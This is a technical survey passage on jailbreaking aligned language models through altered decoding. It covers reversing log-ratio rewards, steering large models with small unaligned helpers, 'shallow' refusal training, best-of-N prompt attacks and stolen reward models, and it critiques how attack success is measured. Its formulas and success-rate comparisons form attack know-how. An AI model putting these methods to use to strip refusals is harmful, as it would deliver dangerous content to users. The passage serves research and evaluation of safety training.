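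A reversed log-ratio might therefore suppress the developer's usual wording of a refusal more than refusal itself. This may not hinder an attacker much, because models word their refusals so uniformly, and a reward that depends on surface wording is well suited to recognising stock openings. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave Llama 2 7B Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its answers began with one of two phrases. Gemma 7B began 96.7% of its answers with a single phrase.

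### The error from working token by token

The reversal formula describes whole answers, but Zhou and colleagues, like Mitchell and colleagues, apply it one token at a time, which ignores the tokens still to come.

Suppose two opening words, A and B, are equally likely under both models. After A, the models assign the same probabilities to every continuation. After B, the base model answers the request half the time and the aligned model 0.1% of the time. With $\alpha = 1$, the exact formula opens with B 99.6% of the time, because only B leads to answers that the base model gives far more often than the aligned model. The token-by-token version compares only the probabilities of the next word, which are the same for both models at this point, so it opens with B half the time.

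Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical bound on this error is loose. The error is smaller when the models already disagree at the first token, because looking ahead is then unnecessary.

To test the approximation, they trained their own models. They fine-tuned a base model on public dialogues rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a series of aligned models to match the ratings more and more strongly. They trained a second series on the same ratings with the preferences reversed. They also applied token-by-token reversal to each aligned model, which required no further training. They scored all the outputs with a reward model trained on the same dialogues.

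Over most of the range, the safer the aligned model was, the more harmful its reversed version became. Reversal by decoding even produced more harmful text than training on reversed preferences, which is surprising because decoding only approximates that training. But for the most strongly trained models, decoding produced far less harmful text than training did, especially at high guidance strength. Its outputs in those cases were often too short to contain much harm. Zhou and colleagues suspect that reversing such models requires changes planned across the whole answer, which a token-level rule can't make.

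The experiment gives the reversal argument limited support. All the models learned from one dataset. The scores measured how closely a text resembled the answers that human raters had rejected in that dataset, so a text can get a very bad score without containing any correct or useful information.

### How much steering does a firm refusal take?

Reversing the log-ratio starts from the base model. If the user steers the aligned model instead, the amount of steering depends on how firmly it refuses. Suppose it refuses a certain request with probability 0.999 and otherwise answers. To make the two outcomes equally likely, the reward for answering must exceed the reward for refusing by

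$$\frac{r_{\mathrm{answer}} - r_{\mathrm{refuse}}}{\beta} = \ln\frac{0.999}{0.001} = \ln 999 \approx 6.9$$

The distance from the original model is then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.001} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.999} \approx 2.8 \text{ nats}$$

In the earlier example, where the base model answered with probability 0.6, the log-ratio between the base and aligned models gives a gap of 7.3, slightly more than this user needs.

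With best-of-N, a user needs 693 draws for an even chance of getting at least one answer. If the reward model always picks an answer when the draws include one, the KL divergence is again 2.8 nats, because the chance of an answer is again even. The standard upper bound for best-of-N is 5.5 nats here, about twice the actual divergence.

| Probability of refusing | Scaled reward gap for even odds | KL divergence (nats) | Draws for an even chance of one answer |
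|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 2.8 | 693 |
| 0.999999 | 13.8 | 6.2 | 693,147 |

Making answers very unlikely defends much better against repeated sampling than against guidance. If a developer makes answers a thousand times rarer, an attacker who relies on repeated sampling needs a thousand times as many samples. With a suitable reward, the attacker only needs to add 6.9 (ln 1000) to the gap, and the computation per token stays the same.

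The example is far simpler than real text. It assumes that the reward always distinguishes answers from refusals, but with best-of-N even rare mistakes matter. If one refusal in 500 scored higher than the single answer among 693 drafts, the software would select a refusal about three times in four. The example also treats all answers alike, whether precise, vague or wrong. It reduces the decision to a single step, while a real model can start to answer and then stop. The same 2.8 nats could come from one large shift at the first word or from many small shifts that gradually degrade the text.

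### Refusal training as a distorted forecast

Many users want to steer a large aligned model but don't have its base version. In *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) take the correction from two small models, one with safety behaviour and one without. They use the arithmetic of *DExperts* with the opposite aim. It isn't obvious why this should work, because the large model's refusals came from a separate and probably more elaborate training process.

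In *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration*, Lu, Guo and Kong (2026) offer an explanation from the theory of forecasting, treating a language model as a forecaster of the next token. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. Here, the outcome being forecast is the token that the large model would have produced before safety training. On harmless questions, safety training usually leaves that token unchanged. On harmful ones, the aligned model predicts a refusal instead, so its forecasts are systematically wrong by this standard. Lu and colleagues stress that this is a convenient way to model the effect of safety training, not an account of how the training works.

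The theory uses three forecasts: $p_L$ from the large aligned model, $p_u$ from a small unaligned model and $p_a$ from a small aligned one. It assumes that the small unaligned model is calibrated, meaning that whenever it gives a token a 30% chance, the large model would have produced that token 30% of the time before safety training. It also assumes that, across all the situations in which the small unaligned model makes the same forecast, the small aligned model's forecasts match the large aligned model's on average.

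The two small models then show how safety training shifts a forecast, and the rule applies the opposite shift to the large model. If the measure of error is the usual logarithmic loss, which is the negative log-probability given to the token that actually occurs, the rule is

$$p^*(v) \;\propto\; p_L(v)\, \frac{p_u(v)}{p_a(v)}$$

which is what Zhao and colleagues' method amounts to when the guidance strength is 1. Lu and colleagues define the gain as the loss of the large aligned model minus the loss of the corrected one. They prove that the average gain is at least the average of

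$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_u \,\|\, p_a)$$

so the correction helps whenever the two small models disagree. Their Theorem 4.1 has the inequality's sign reversed relative to this definition. As printed, it would mean that the correction makes the forecasts worse. The proof and a later theorem in the appendix have it the right way round.

Lu and colleagues also prove that no rule can guarantee a larger gain from the same three forecasts. In the least favourable situation that satisfies both assumptions, the large model always makes the same forecast, and even the best possible rule gains only the divergence between the small models. They then show that their rule gains at least this much in every other case.

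The assumptions are strict, and the second can fail when the large model refuses more firmly than the small aligned model. If the small unaligned model answers a request with probability 0.6, the small aligned model with probability 0.01, and the large model with probability 0.001, the rule raises the large model's probability only to 0.13, because safety training changed the large model more than the difference between the small models suggests. If the large model also answered with probability 0.01, the rule would return 0.6, the same probability as the small unaligned model. In general, the large model affects the result only where its probabilities differ from those of the small aligned model.

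Lu and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for imperfect small models, which subtracts an error term that shrinks to zero as the small models approach the ideal. If the error is large enough, the guarantee becomes negative and therefore useless. Users can't work out from the theory in advance whether this will happen, because nobody can observe what the large model would have produced before its safety training.

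Small probabilities also cause a problem. If one small model gives a meaningless token a probability of one in a billion and the other gives it one in a million, the rule multiplies that token's probability by a thousand, even though the difference may be pure noise. A rule based on squared error adds the difference between the two probabilities instead of multiplying by their ratio. This is more stable but often changes the probabilities too little, and Lu and colleagues combine the two approaches. They note that their framework could also move an unsafe model towards a safer one or transfer skills between models. They consider jailbreaking the easiest of these applications because it tolerates noisy predictions best.

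### The first few tokens

Several experiments suggest that most of the steering is needed at the beginning of an answer, which the KL divergence in the two-outcome example does not show.

Zhao and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B Chat with a version they fine-tuned to answer over 95% of malicious questions. They gave both models the same questions and partial answers, then measured the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities. Averaged over 500 samples, the divergence was highest for the first tokens and fell as the answer grew. The two models shared more than half of their ten most likely tokens, and this overlap increased with length. If the small models in a steering scheme behave like this, the ratio of their token probabilities approaches 1 after the first tokens, and the large model writes most of the answer with little interference from them.

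Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken model write harmful answers to their 330 instructions, then measured how far an aligned model's predictions differed from its base model's at each token. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the difference was much larger over the first few tokens than later. They call this pattern "shallow safety alignment".

In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues tested base models, which have had no refusal training. Llama 2's base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions. When they made its answers begin with a short refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For Gemma's base model, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The models' original training text evidently contained enough refusals for them to continue one, so refusal training only has to supply the first words. Conversely, as Qi and colleagues placed more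 tokens of a harmful answer at the start of an aligned model's reply, the share of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50%.

Qi and colleagues attribute the fact that training changes little beyond the opening of an answer to the data. People who write example answers don't begin to explain something dangerous and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model receives rewards for answers it writes itself. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

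*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. When training rewards a token, it raises that token's logit in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. A base model rarely starts with a refusal, so training strongly raises the logits of a refusal's first words. The words after those are predictable, so $p$ is high and training changes their logits little. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the later tokens are almost certain, standard training leaves the model's predictions at those positions close to the base model's. However, in the two Llama base models they measured, the probability of the next token in a refusal or a harmful answer levelled off at around 0.5, where the effect of training on the logit is still about half its maximum. The tendency is therefore weaker in real models than in the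 extreme case the theorem describes.

"Shallow" is also a matter of degree. For a Llama 3.1 8B model, Bach and colleagues found an average divergence of about 1.8 nats per token at the start of an answer and about 0.5 nats towards the twentieth token. If it stayed at 0.5 for another hundred tokens, those tokens would contribute 50 nats, far more than the opening. Much of this may be formatting, but the later predictions clearly differ from the base model's.

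### Weakness at any step

Protecting the opening of a response for longer may not solve the problem, because refusals seem to be weak for other reasons too. Park and Kim (2026), in *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety*, inserted short runs of tokens at different points in a model's output and found that an insertion at any step could substantially change how safe the rest was. They describe shallow safety as a special case of this wider weakness. They also examined refusal directions, which are patterns in a model's internal activations that accompany refusing. How closely a model's activations matched these patterns did not predict how well it withstood an insertion.

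Lyu and colleagues measured the same effect by letting a model start a proper refusal, cutting it off at a random point and adding the beginning of a harmful answer. Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 2 9B then continued with harmful text more than 75% of the time, even when the inserted passage was only 10 tokens long. The researchers attribute this to language models' tendency to continue whatever the most recent text has begun, whether that is a story or a harmful answer. When they trained a model to recover from harmful openings, it became much more resistant to those than to harmful text inserted later in the answer. With a harmful passage of 25 tokens, the attack succeeded 3.8% of the time at the start of the answer and 18.4% of the time at a random position.

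In these experiments the researchers supplied the harmful tokens themselves. Reward-guided decoding has to get the aligned model to generate them, which is harder if they are very unlikely. But the reward applies at every step, so if a steered model starts to answer and then reverts to refusing, the reward can push it towards answering again. The insertion experiments suggest that one successful push may be enough to keep the model answering for a long stretch of text.

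Newer training methods may not fit the early-token pattern. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before they answer, and reports high divergence from the base model at every position on safety questions, but little on general ones. Steering only the opening is therefore less likely to be enough. The reversal that Zhou and colleagues describe could still work, because larger divergence also means a larger log-ratio for an attacker to reverse. However, the token-level approximation might not work on such a model, since it failed on their most strongly trained ones.

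### What steering cannot add

All these methods multiply probabilities that come from existing models. If the correct instructions for some task have a probability of $10^{-30}$ and a vague reply has a probability near 1, the instructions need a scaled reward advantage of 69 to become as likely as the reply. The reward would also have to be higher for the correct instructions than for an enormous number of similar texts that are wrong.

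A reward that can be used to identify correct answers may not help a model produce them. Razin and colleagues trained a log-ratio reward on puzzles whose solution is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. On new puzzles, the reward separated correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy, but the language model used to compute it generated no correct routes, even for the puzzles it had trained on.

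A steered model's abilities depend largely on pretraining. When Mitchell and colleagues combined models of different sizes, a larger pretrained model mainly improved factual accuracy, while fine-tuning effects taken from a larger model mainly improved helpfulness. Undoing refusal training changes whether a model uses its knowledge for a harmful request, but it does not teach the model anything new. A helper model can add its own knowledge because its probabilities are also part of the formula. But if none of the models has learned how to do something, a stronger reward only makes their guesses more likely.

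## How often do steered models comply with harmful requests?

In theory, a suitable reward can cancel refusal training. Researchers have tested this on real models since 2024, and their reported success rates range from 4% to 100%. Much of this spread comes from differences between models and methods, but some comes from how the researchers counted successes.

### Ways of counting

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that count as answered. The easiest way to measure it is keyword matching, in which software searches each response for stock refusal phrases and counts a success if it finds none. Gibberish therefore counts as a success, and so does a lecture that avoids the usual phrases. A response that apologises and then answers the request can be counted as a failure.

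Other studies use a classifier, a model trained to label text as harmful or harmless. Classifiers can give very different results. In one test by Zhou and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation tool labelled 35.5% of a steered Llama 2 model's responses harmful, while Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, labelled 60.2% of them harmful. The moderation tool reads only the response, whereas Llama Guard also reads the question, so it can recognise a short harmful answer that looks innocent out of context.

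The names of the test sets are also confusing. HarmBench, for example, is the name of both a collection of harmful requests and a classifier for judging the responses. Some researchers use the requests but score the responses by keyword matching, so their results are not comparable with those from the classifier.

### Reversing a model's safety training

Zhou and colleagues' method starts from a base model and pushes it away from its aligned version. They tested it on four families of 7-billion-parameter models: Llama 1, Llama 2, Mistral and Alpaca. They took 200 harmful and 200 harmless questions from each of three public collections, and both classifiers labelled every response. They compared the method with three alternatives that also require no training: the base model instructed to behave maliciously, the aligned model instructed likewise, and a contrast between two copies of the base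 model given opposite instructions.

Reversal produced the highest harmful rate in 43 of 48 comparisons. The comparisons cover every combination of four model families, three collections, two kinds of question and two classifiers. All five exceptions involve harmful questions scored by OpenAI's moderation tool. On average across all comparisons, 38% of the reversed models' responses were harmful, compared with 21% for the maliciously instructed base models and 7% for the aligned models.

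These figures overstate the effect on compliance, because half of the questions were harmless. Averaged across the two classifiers, reversal raised Llama 2's rate of harmful responses from 32% to 46% on harmful questions and from 11% to 28% on harmless ones. The reversed model was more hostile in general as well as more willing to answer. It had also received the malicious instruction. Zhou and colleagues explain that this instruction tends to produce a few harmful words at the start of a response, and both models then treat the exchange as harmful.

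As guidance strength increased, the harmful rate typically rose and then fell, which is a sign of over-optimisation.

Zhou and colleagues also claim that the safer an aligned model is, the more harmful it becomes when reversed. Some of their results on released models are relevant to this claim. Three of the four model families share a list of tokens, so they could combine the base model of one family with the aligned model of another. The table gives the average harmful rate for each combination. The last row shows how often each aligned model produced harmful text by itself when instructed to be malicious.

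| Base model | Aligned model from Llama 2 | Aligned model from Llama 1 | Aligned model from Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 33.5% | 32.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2 | 42.2% | 41.3% | 31.8% |
| Alpaca | 46.2% | 42.8% | 47.0% |
| None (aligned model alone) | 2.1% | 5.5% | 9.0% |

For the two Llama base models, the safest aligned model gave the most harmful reversal, as the claim predicts, but only by about a point. Alpaca's base model contradicts the claim, because it produced the most harm when paired with its own aligned version, the least safe of the three. The claim also failed for the most strongly aligned of the models that Zhou and colleagues trained themselves. The evidence therefore supports a tendency, with exceptions among the most strongly aligned models.

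All these results are for base models, which had no firm refusals to overcome. They show how much harm someone can get from a base model and an aligned model released together, but not whether an aligned model keeps refusing when someone steers it.

### A small model without refusals steers a large one

Zhao and colleagues steered aligned models with up to 70 billion parameters, using two 7-billion-parameter models, one aligned and one fine-tuned to answer harmful questions. They counted successes with AdvBench's own rule, which researchers usually implement as keyword matching.

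| Aligned model | AdvBench, unsteered | AdvBench, steered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.2% | 99.2% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 1.3% | 99.4% |
| Baichuan2 13B | 67.7% | 99.2% |
| Vicuna 13B | 85.0% | 100% |
| InternLM 20B | 92.1% | 100% |

When steered, the two Llama 2 models went from almost always refusing harmful requests to almost never refusing them. The other three models provide much weaker evidence of steering's effect because they already complied with most of the requests. InternLM 20B, for example, refused only about one in 13 before steering. Only the Llama 2 models refused often enough to test Zhao and colleagues' claim, based on all five models, that the weakness is universal, and both come from the same developer and model generation.

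For those two, other tests gave similar results. On SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 requests in 45 categories, steering raised the 13-billion-parameter Llama's compliance rate from 12.8% to 96.2%. On 330 requests from SALAD-Bench, another broad collection, the rate rose from 13.9% to 96.5%. The researchers also translated 200 questions into Chinese and French. The steered model complied about 95% of the time in both languages, compared with 78.5% in Chinese and 38% in French without steering.

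The success rate depends heavily on the helper model. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter helper complied with 96.5% of the AdvBench requests when used alone, so the large models were matching a small model that hardly ever refused. When Zhao and colleagues replaced this helper with a base model trained neither to refuse nor to answer harmful questions, the success rate on Llama 2 70B Chat fell from 99.2% to 35.7%. A fine-tuned helper with 1.3 billion parameters reached 74.0%. The near-perfect results therefore require fine-tuning a small model first, even though the large model's weights stay as released.

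Zhao and colleagues compared the steered large model's answers with those of the helper, which itself readily complies with harmful requests, and found that the large model was not copying the helper's wording. The answers were close in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.79 on a scale where identical texts score 1, but they shared only about a fifth of their two-word sequences. This comparison can't show which model supplied the facts.

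### Firmer refusals in gpt-oss-120b

Developers have changed how they train models to refuse since Llama 2 came out in 2023. Lu and colleagues tested two later models: Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary chat model, and gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before it answers and which OpenAI trained to consider safety rules as it does so. They steered each target with a smaller aligned model from a related family and a version of that smaller model without refusals as the helpers. They used 200 requests from HarmBench and 200 from a similar collection, StrongREJECT, and scored the responses with HarmBench's classifier.

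They compared four ways of combining the models. Zhao and colleagues' method, in the version used here, adjusts only the opening tokens. The other three adjust every token, by multiplication, addition or a hybrid of the two.

Only the hybrid made gpt-oss-120b comply with harmful requests about as often as the small helper model without refusals did. With every other method, compliance stayed below 30%. The choice of method mattered much less on Llama 3.3 70B.

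Newer refusal training made a difference, because it largely withstood a method that had removed almost all of Llama 2's refusals. But it withstood only the existing steering formulas, and a modified formula got past it within six months of gpt-oss-120b's release. The experiment also compared only two models, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B. They differ in architecture, training data and whether they reason before answering, so the experiment can't identify which difference made the older methods fail.

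In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues replaced harmful requests with mathematical questions. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to refuse these questions, and steered it with two small models, one that answers them and one that refuses them. An attempt counts as a success if the model gives a final answer, right or wrong, so nobody has to judge what counts as harmful. Each row of the table covers 300 problems.

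| Problems | Multiplication, opening tokens only | Multiplication, every token | Addition, every token | Hybrid, every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-school word problems | 98% | 100% | 70% | 99% |
| Competition problems, easiest level | 89% | 96% | 74% | 97% |
| Competition problems, middle level | 80% | 96% | 66% | 92% |
| Competition problems, hardest level | 66% | 84% | 51% | 80% |

The first two columns use the same formula and guidance strength, and differ only in whether steering stops after the opening. Steering only the opening was nearly enough for short word problems. On harder problems, which take longer to solve, continuing to steer raised the success rate by as much as 18 points. This fits the earlier evidence that refusal training acts mainly, but not only, on the first tokens. Some of the failures on the hardest problems occurred because the model reached its length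 limit before giving an answer.

Refusing mathematics is an artificial behaviour, learned in brief fine-tuning. It is probably easier to remove than refusals that a developer trains in over months, so these rates are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how often steered models will comply with dangerous requests.

### Recovering a reward from refusals

In *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models*, Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a separate reward model and used it to steer aligned models. This is the most direct test of reward-guided decoding as an attack, since none of the attacks described so far uses a separate reward model.

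The researchers did not have any developer's training reward, so they used inverse reinforcement learning to infer one from an aligned model's responses to harmful prompts. A second model, which initially had no safety training, wrote its own responses, and a reward model learned to score the aligned model's responses higher. The second model was then trained to earn a better score. As its responses became harder to tell apart from the aligned model's, the reward model had to learn finer distinctions, and the two kept improving in turn. Finally, the researchers reversed the sign of the reward so that decoding favoured text unlike the aligned model's.

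The small reward model takes text as input, so it doesn't need to share a vocabulary with the model it steers. Qian and colleagues could therefore apply a reward recovered only from Llama 3.1 8B to models from other developers. On each target model, they also reran two methods that contrast small helper models. One, adapted from Zhou and colleagues, contrasts a base model with its aligned version. The other, from Zhao and colleagues, uses a fine-tuned helper. The table shows success rates measured by keyword matching.

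| Aligned model | Base-model helper, HarmBench | Fine-tuned helper, HarmBench | Recovered reward, HarmBench | Recovered reward, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.5% | 83.5% | 86.0% | 85.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.0% | 88.5% | 91.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 65.5% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.5% | 52.0% | 62.5% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 36.0% | 43.0% | 60.5% | 48.5% |
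| Qwen3 14B | 29.5% | 45.0% | 54.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.0% | 8.5% | 37.5% | 26.5% |

The recovered reward had the highest HarmBench rate on all seven models. On the two Llamas and Gemma 7B, its lead over the fine-tuned helper is too small to mean much. The rates are all multiples of half a point, which implies 200 requests, so a lead of 2.5 points is five requests. The lead is substantial on Qwen2.5 14B (17.5 points) and Gemma 2 27B (29 points).

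The target model matters more than the method. Steering with the same reward succeeded on 91.0% of requests with Llama 3.1 70B and 37.5% with Gemma 2 27B. Size doesn't explain the gap, since the larger model was easier to steer. The reward came from a Llama model, so it may work best on the way Llama models refuse. But Llama was also the easiest family to steer with the other two methods, which used different helpers for each target.

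In Qian and colleagues' tests on AdvBench, Zhao and colleagues' method succeeded on 82.7% of requests with Llama 3.1 70B but on only 5.7% with Gemma 2 27B. In the original experiments, it had succeeded on 99% or more with every target. Both papers appear to use similar scoring on this test set, so a rough comparison is fair, and it suggests that the original figures don't hold for other model families. Base-model helpers did much better than before, reaching 77.9% on Llama 3.1 70B compared with an earlier 35.7% on Llama 2 70B Chat. Qian and colleagues tuned the guidance strength for each target, which may explain part of the improvement.

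The paper does not report how often the unsteered models complied, which makes the high rates hard to interpret. On Gemma 2 27B, one of the prompt-based attacks tested for comparison succeeded only 3.5% of the time, so the unsteered model presumably refused nearly everything and steering caused most of the 37.5%. On Llama 3.1 70B, even the weakest attack in the comparison succeeded 62% of the time. Either almost any attack works on that model, or many of these requests did not trigger stock refusal phrases even without an attack.

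Keyword matching is particularly generous to this method. Most of the aligned model's responses to harmful prompts were presumably refusals, so the reward model learned to recognise refusals. Reversing it steers the text away from them, and keyword matching then counts any response without a refusal phrase as a success. A method could therefore score well by changing only the wording. This may have happened with Qwen2.5 14B, where 60.5% of responses counted as successes but a GPT judge gave an average severity of only 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 5.

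A further experiment helps to explain what the reward contributes. Qian and colleagues used decoding to force an agreeable opening, then let the model continue by itself. This succeeded on 53.0% of requests with Llama 3.1 8B and 21.5% with Qwen2.5 14B, compared with 85.2% and 48.5% respectively when the reward guided decoding. The models often began with the agreeable opening and then went back to refusing.

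The other experiment used a simpler reward, trained to tell the aligned model's responses from those of a second model that never improved. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering with this reward had a HarmBench success rate of 76.0%, 10 points below the full method. On Qwen2.5 14B, which was harder to steer, the rate was 38.0%, 22.5 points below the full method.

An attacker might not need a model without safety training. Qian and colleagues replaced the untrained second model with an aligned one and learned a reward from the difference in caution between two released models, one stricter than the other. This reward still reached 86.5% on Llama 3.1 8B.

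The method also works to a limited degree on closed models whose providers reveal the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. It succeeded on 15.5% of HarmBench requests with GPT-4o and 59.5% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Best-of-N on prompts and answers

In *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) apply best-of-N to jailbreaking, but select prompts instead of answers. A small language model writes many continuations of a harmful request, and the aligned model responds to each. The attack succeeds if at least one response passes the scoring rule. The aligned model's decoding is unchanged, so this is a prompt attack that uses the mathematics of reward-guided decoding.

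An earlier version of the paper, *LIAR* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), gives results for 104 AdvBench requests, based on keyword matching over roughly the first 30 tokens of each response.

| Aligned or base model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 71.8% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.3% | 73.9% | 96.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 12.6% | 53.1% | 97.1% |
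| Vicuna 13B | 0.9% | 31.4% | 79.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.7% | 2.3% | 3.9% |

Repeated attempts make most of these models comply with more requests but have little effect on Llama 2. If every request to Llama 2 had the same 0.65% chance of success on each attempt, 100 attempts would succeed at least once for about 48% of requests. They actually succeeded for four of the 104 requests, or 3.85%. These results would fit a model that complied about one time in six on four requests and never on the other hundred. An average success rate can therefore be a poor guide to what repeated sampling will achieve, because the successes may all come from a few requests.

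Llama 2 70B Chat's unsteered rate of 0.2% on AdvBench corresponds to one request out of 520. It doesn't follow that any given request would succeed if someone generated a few hundred answers and chose among them.

Beetham and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best possible choice of prompts as the number of attempts grows. The remaining gap in average reward is at most

$$\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^* \,\|\, \rho_0)}{N-1}$$

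where $\rho_0$ is the small model that writes the prompts and $\rho^*$ is the ideal prompt writer. If the prompts that would work are very unlikely under the small model, the divergence is large and the guarantee means little at 100 attempts. That may be what happened with Llama 2.

They also propose a measure of how well a model resists jailbreaks, which they call the safety net, and report that models with higher values were harder to attack. The highest and lowest values did belong to the most and least resistant models in this small group, Llama 2 7B (253) and Falcon 7B (211). But Pythia's value was badly misleading. It was 248, slightly above Vicuna 7B's 246, even though Pythia complied on the first attempt 76% of the time.

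The small model adds its own text to the request, so the longer prompt may ask for something different from the original. Beetham and colleagues acknowledge that keyword matching can't detect this. A response to an altered and perhaps harmless question would count as a success.

An older attack that Zhao and colleagues reran for comparison comes closer to best-of-N over answers. It leaves the prompt unchanged and searches over sampling settings, such as the amount of randomness. It succeeded on between 61% and 80% of AdvBench requests with Llama 2 70B Chat, depending on which setting it varied, and needed no reward or helper model. Its responses had less than half the average harm score of those from steering. The attack's inventors reported that it never succeeded when the model had a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. Zhao and colleagues'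 steering still succeeded at least 96.5% of the time with a system prompt.

### Current models and ordinary reward models

Most of these targets are old by the standards of late 2026. The newest open-weight models with published success rates in these studies are gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 14B, both from 2025. They are also the only two that reason before answering. Both were harder to steer than the Llama models, although each was scored by a different rule. None of these studies tested Kimi K3.1 Pro or any other model near the current open-weight frontier.

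Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs*, come closest, with tests on GLM-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They steer with a small trained controller instead of a reward model, and they estimate token probabilities from sampled text, so the method works even when a provider doesn't disclose them. On HarmBench requests, their method had a higher average harm score on both models than the four prompt-based attacks they compared it with. The results show that altered decoding can still affect recent models, but they don't show how many harmful requests those models would answer, because the paper doesn't report success rates.

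Nobody has tested an ordinary reward model either. Developers publish many of these, and a user could download one that scores general helpfulness and decode with it immediately. Qian and colleagues built their reward for the attack, and the other methods derive theirs from pairs of models chosen because one refuses and the other doesn't. A general reward may be too weak a signal. The one Li and colleagues used in their segment search barely induced refusals in a Llama model, and such a reward may be equally poor at removing them, though one trained mostly on helpfulness could behave differently. Qian and colleagues' simpler reward lost more than a third of the full method's successes on Qwen2.5 14B, which also suggests that the quality of the reward matters most where refusals are firm.

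## Are the answers competent enough to be dangerous?

Many of the attack success rates for steered models come from keyword matching, a test that a model can pass without giving the user anything useful.

### What the scoring rules accept

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared several scoring rules with human judgement. Five people rated 1,361 responses to forbidden requests on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). Keyword matching gave scores that were 0.48 too high on average. It also tended to rank attack methods in the opposite order to the human raters, with a correlation of −0.39. Souly and colleagues suggest this is because the attacks that suppressed refusals best also tended to make a model's answers worse, even on harmless exam questions.

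Trained classifiers came closer to the human ratings. HarmBench's classifier, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned to classify whether a response carries out a described harmful behaviour, gave scores 0.01 too high. OpenAI's moderation tool gave scores 0.16 too low.

Souly and colleagues' own rule, StrongREJECT, is a rubric. A language model decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the software computes

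$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

The rubric gives a score of 0 to refusals and to responses that are neither specific nor convincing. Its average error was 0.01, but it doesn't test whether instructions work, so a fluent, detailed and wrong procedure could still score well. Souly and colleagues chose requests that anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour, which makes the responses easier to judge than expert instructions would be. Other researchers instead have a general-purpose model give each response a single severity score.

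These rules can disagree widely about the same attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight prompt-based attacks on three open-weight models, using 50 AdvBench requests. They used a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of answers, rather than HarmBench's classifier.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT-style rubric |
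|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional framing | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation looks like the best of the eight attacks under keyword matching and the worst under the rubric. When Nguyen and colleagues read the final responses from one model, they found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English.

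An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on which model judges it, even when the instructions stay the same. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, had three language models judge one attack, and its reported success rate ranged from 6% to 88%. In their alternative, a model sees only the response and infers what request it would answer. A judge then decides whether that inferred request matches the original better than similar decoys do. This cut the spread from 82 points to 12 but missed some real successes. Changing the judge can also reverse a comparison between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack whose measured success rate was 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24% on Claude Haiku with a rule-based judge, but 36% and 64% with a ChatGPT judge.

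A response without an explicit refusal is often still a failed attack. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) used a test set of 330 responses with no explicit refusals, and human annotators had labelled only 73 (22%) as successful attacks. Keyword matching would presumably have counted nearly all of them as successes. The most accurate of the six automated rules Mu compared splits each request into sub-questions and scores them separately. It wrongly counted 3.9% of the failures as successes.

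Even small judging errors matter when an attack makes many attempts, as best-of-N does. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of their 50 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times, without any jailbreak, and counted a request as answered if any response passed. The success rate was 100% under keyword matching and 50% under the rubric. Both are far above the 3.9% that Beetham and colleagues reported for Llama 2 7B after 100 altered prompts. But a judge that wrongly passed 0.7% of responses would produce a success rate of about 50% even if the model never complied. Some of the responses were incoherent or off-topic, and Nguyen and colleagues note that the original accuracy checks on StrongREJECT don't cover the model they used as judge.

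### How severe were the steered answers?

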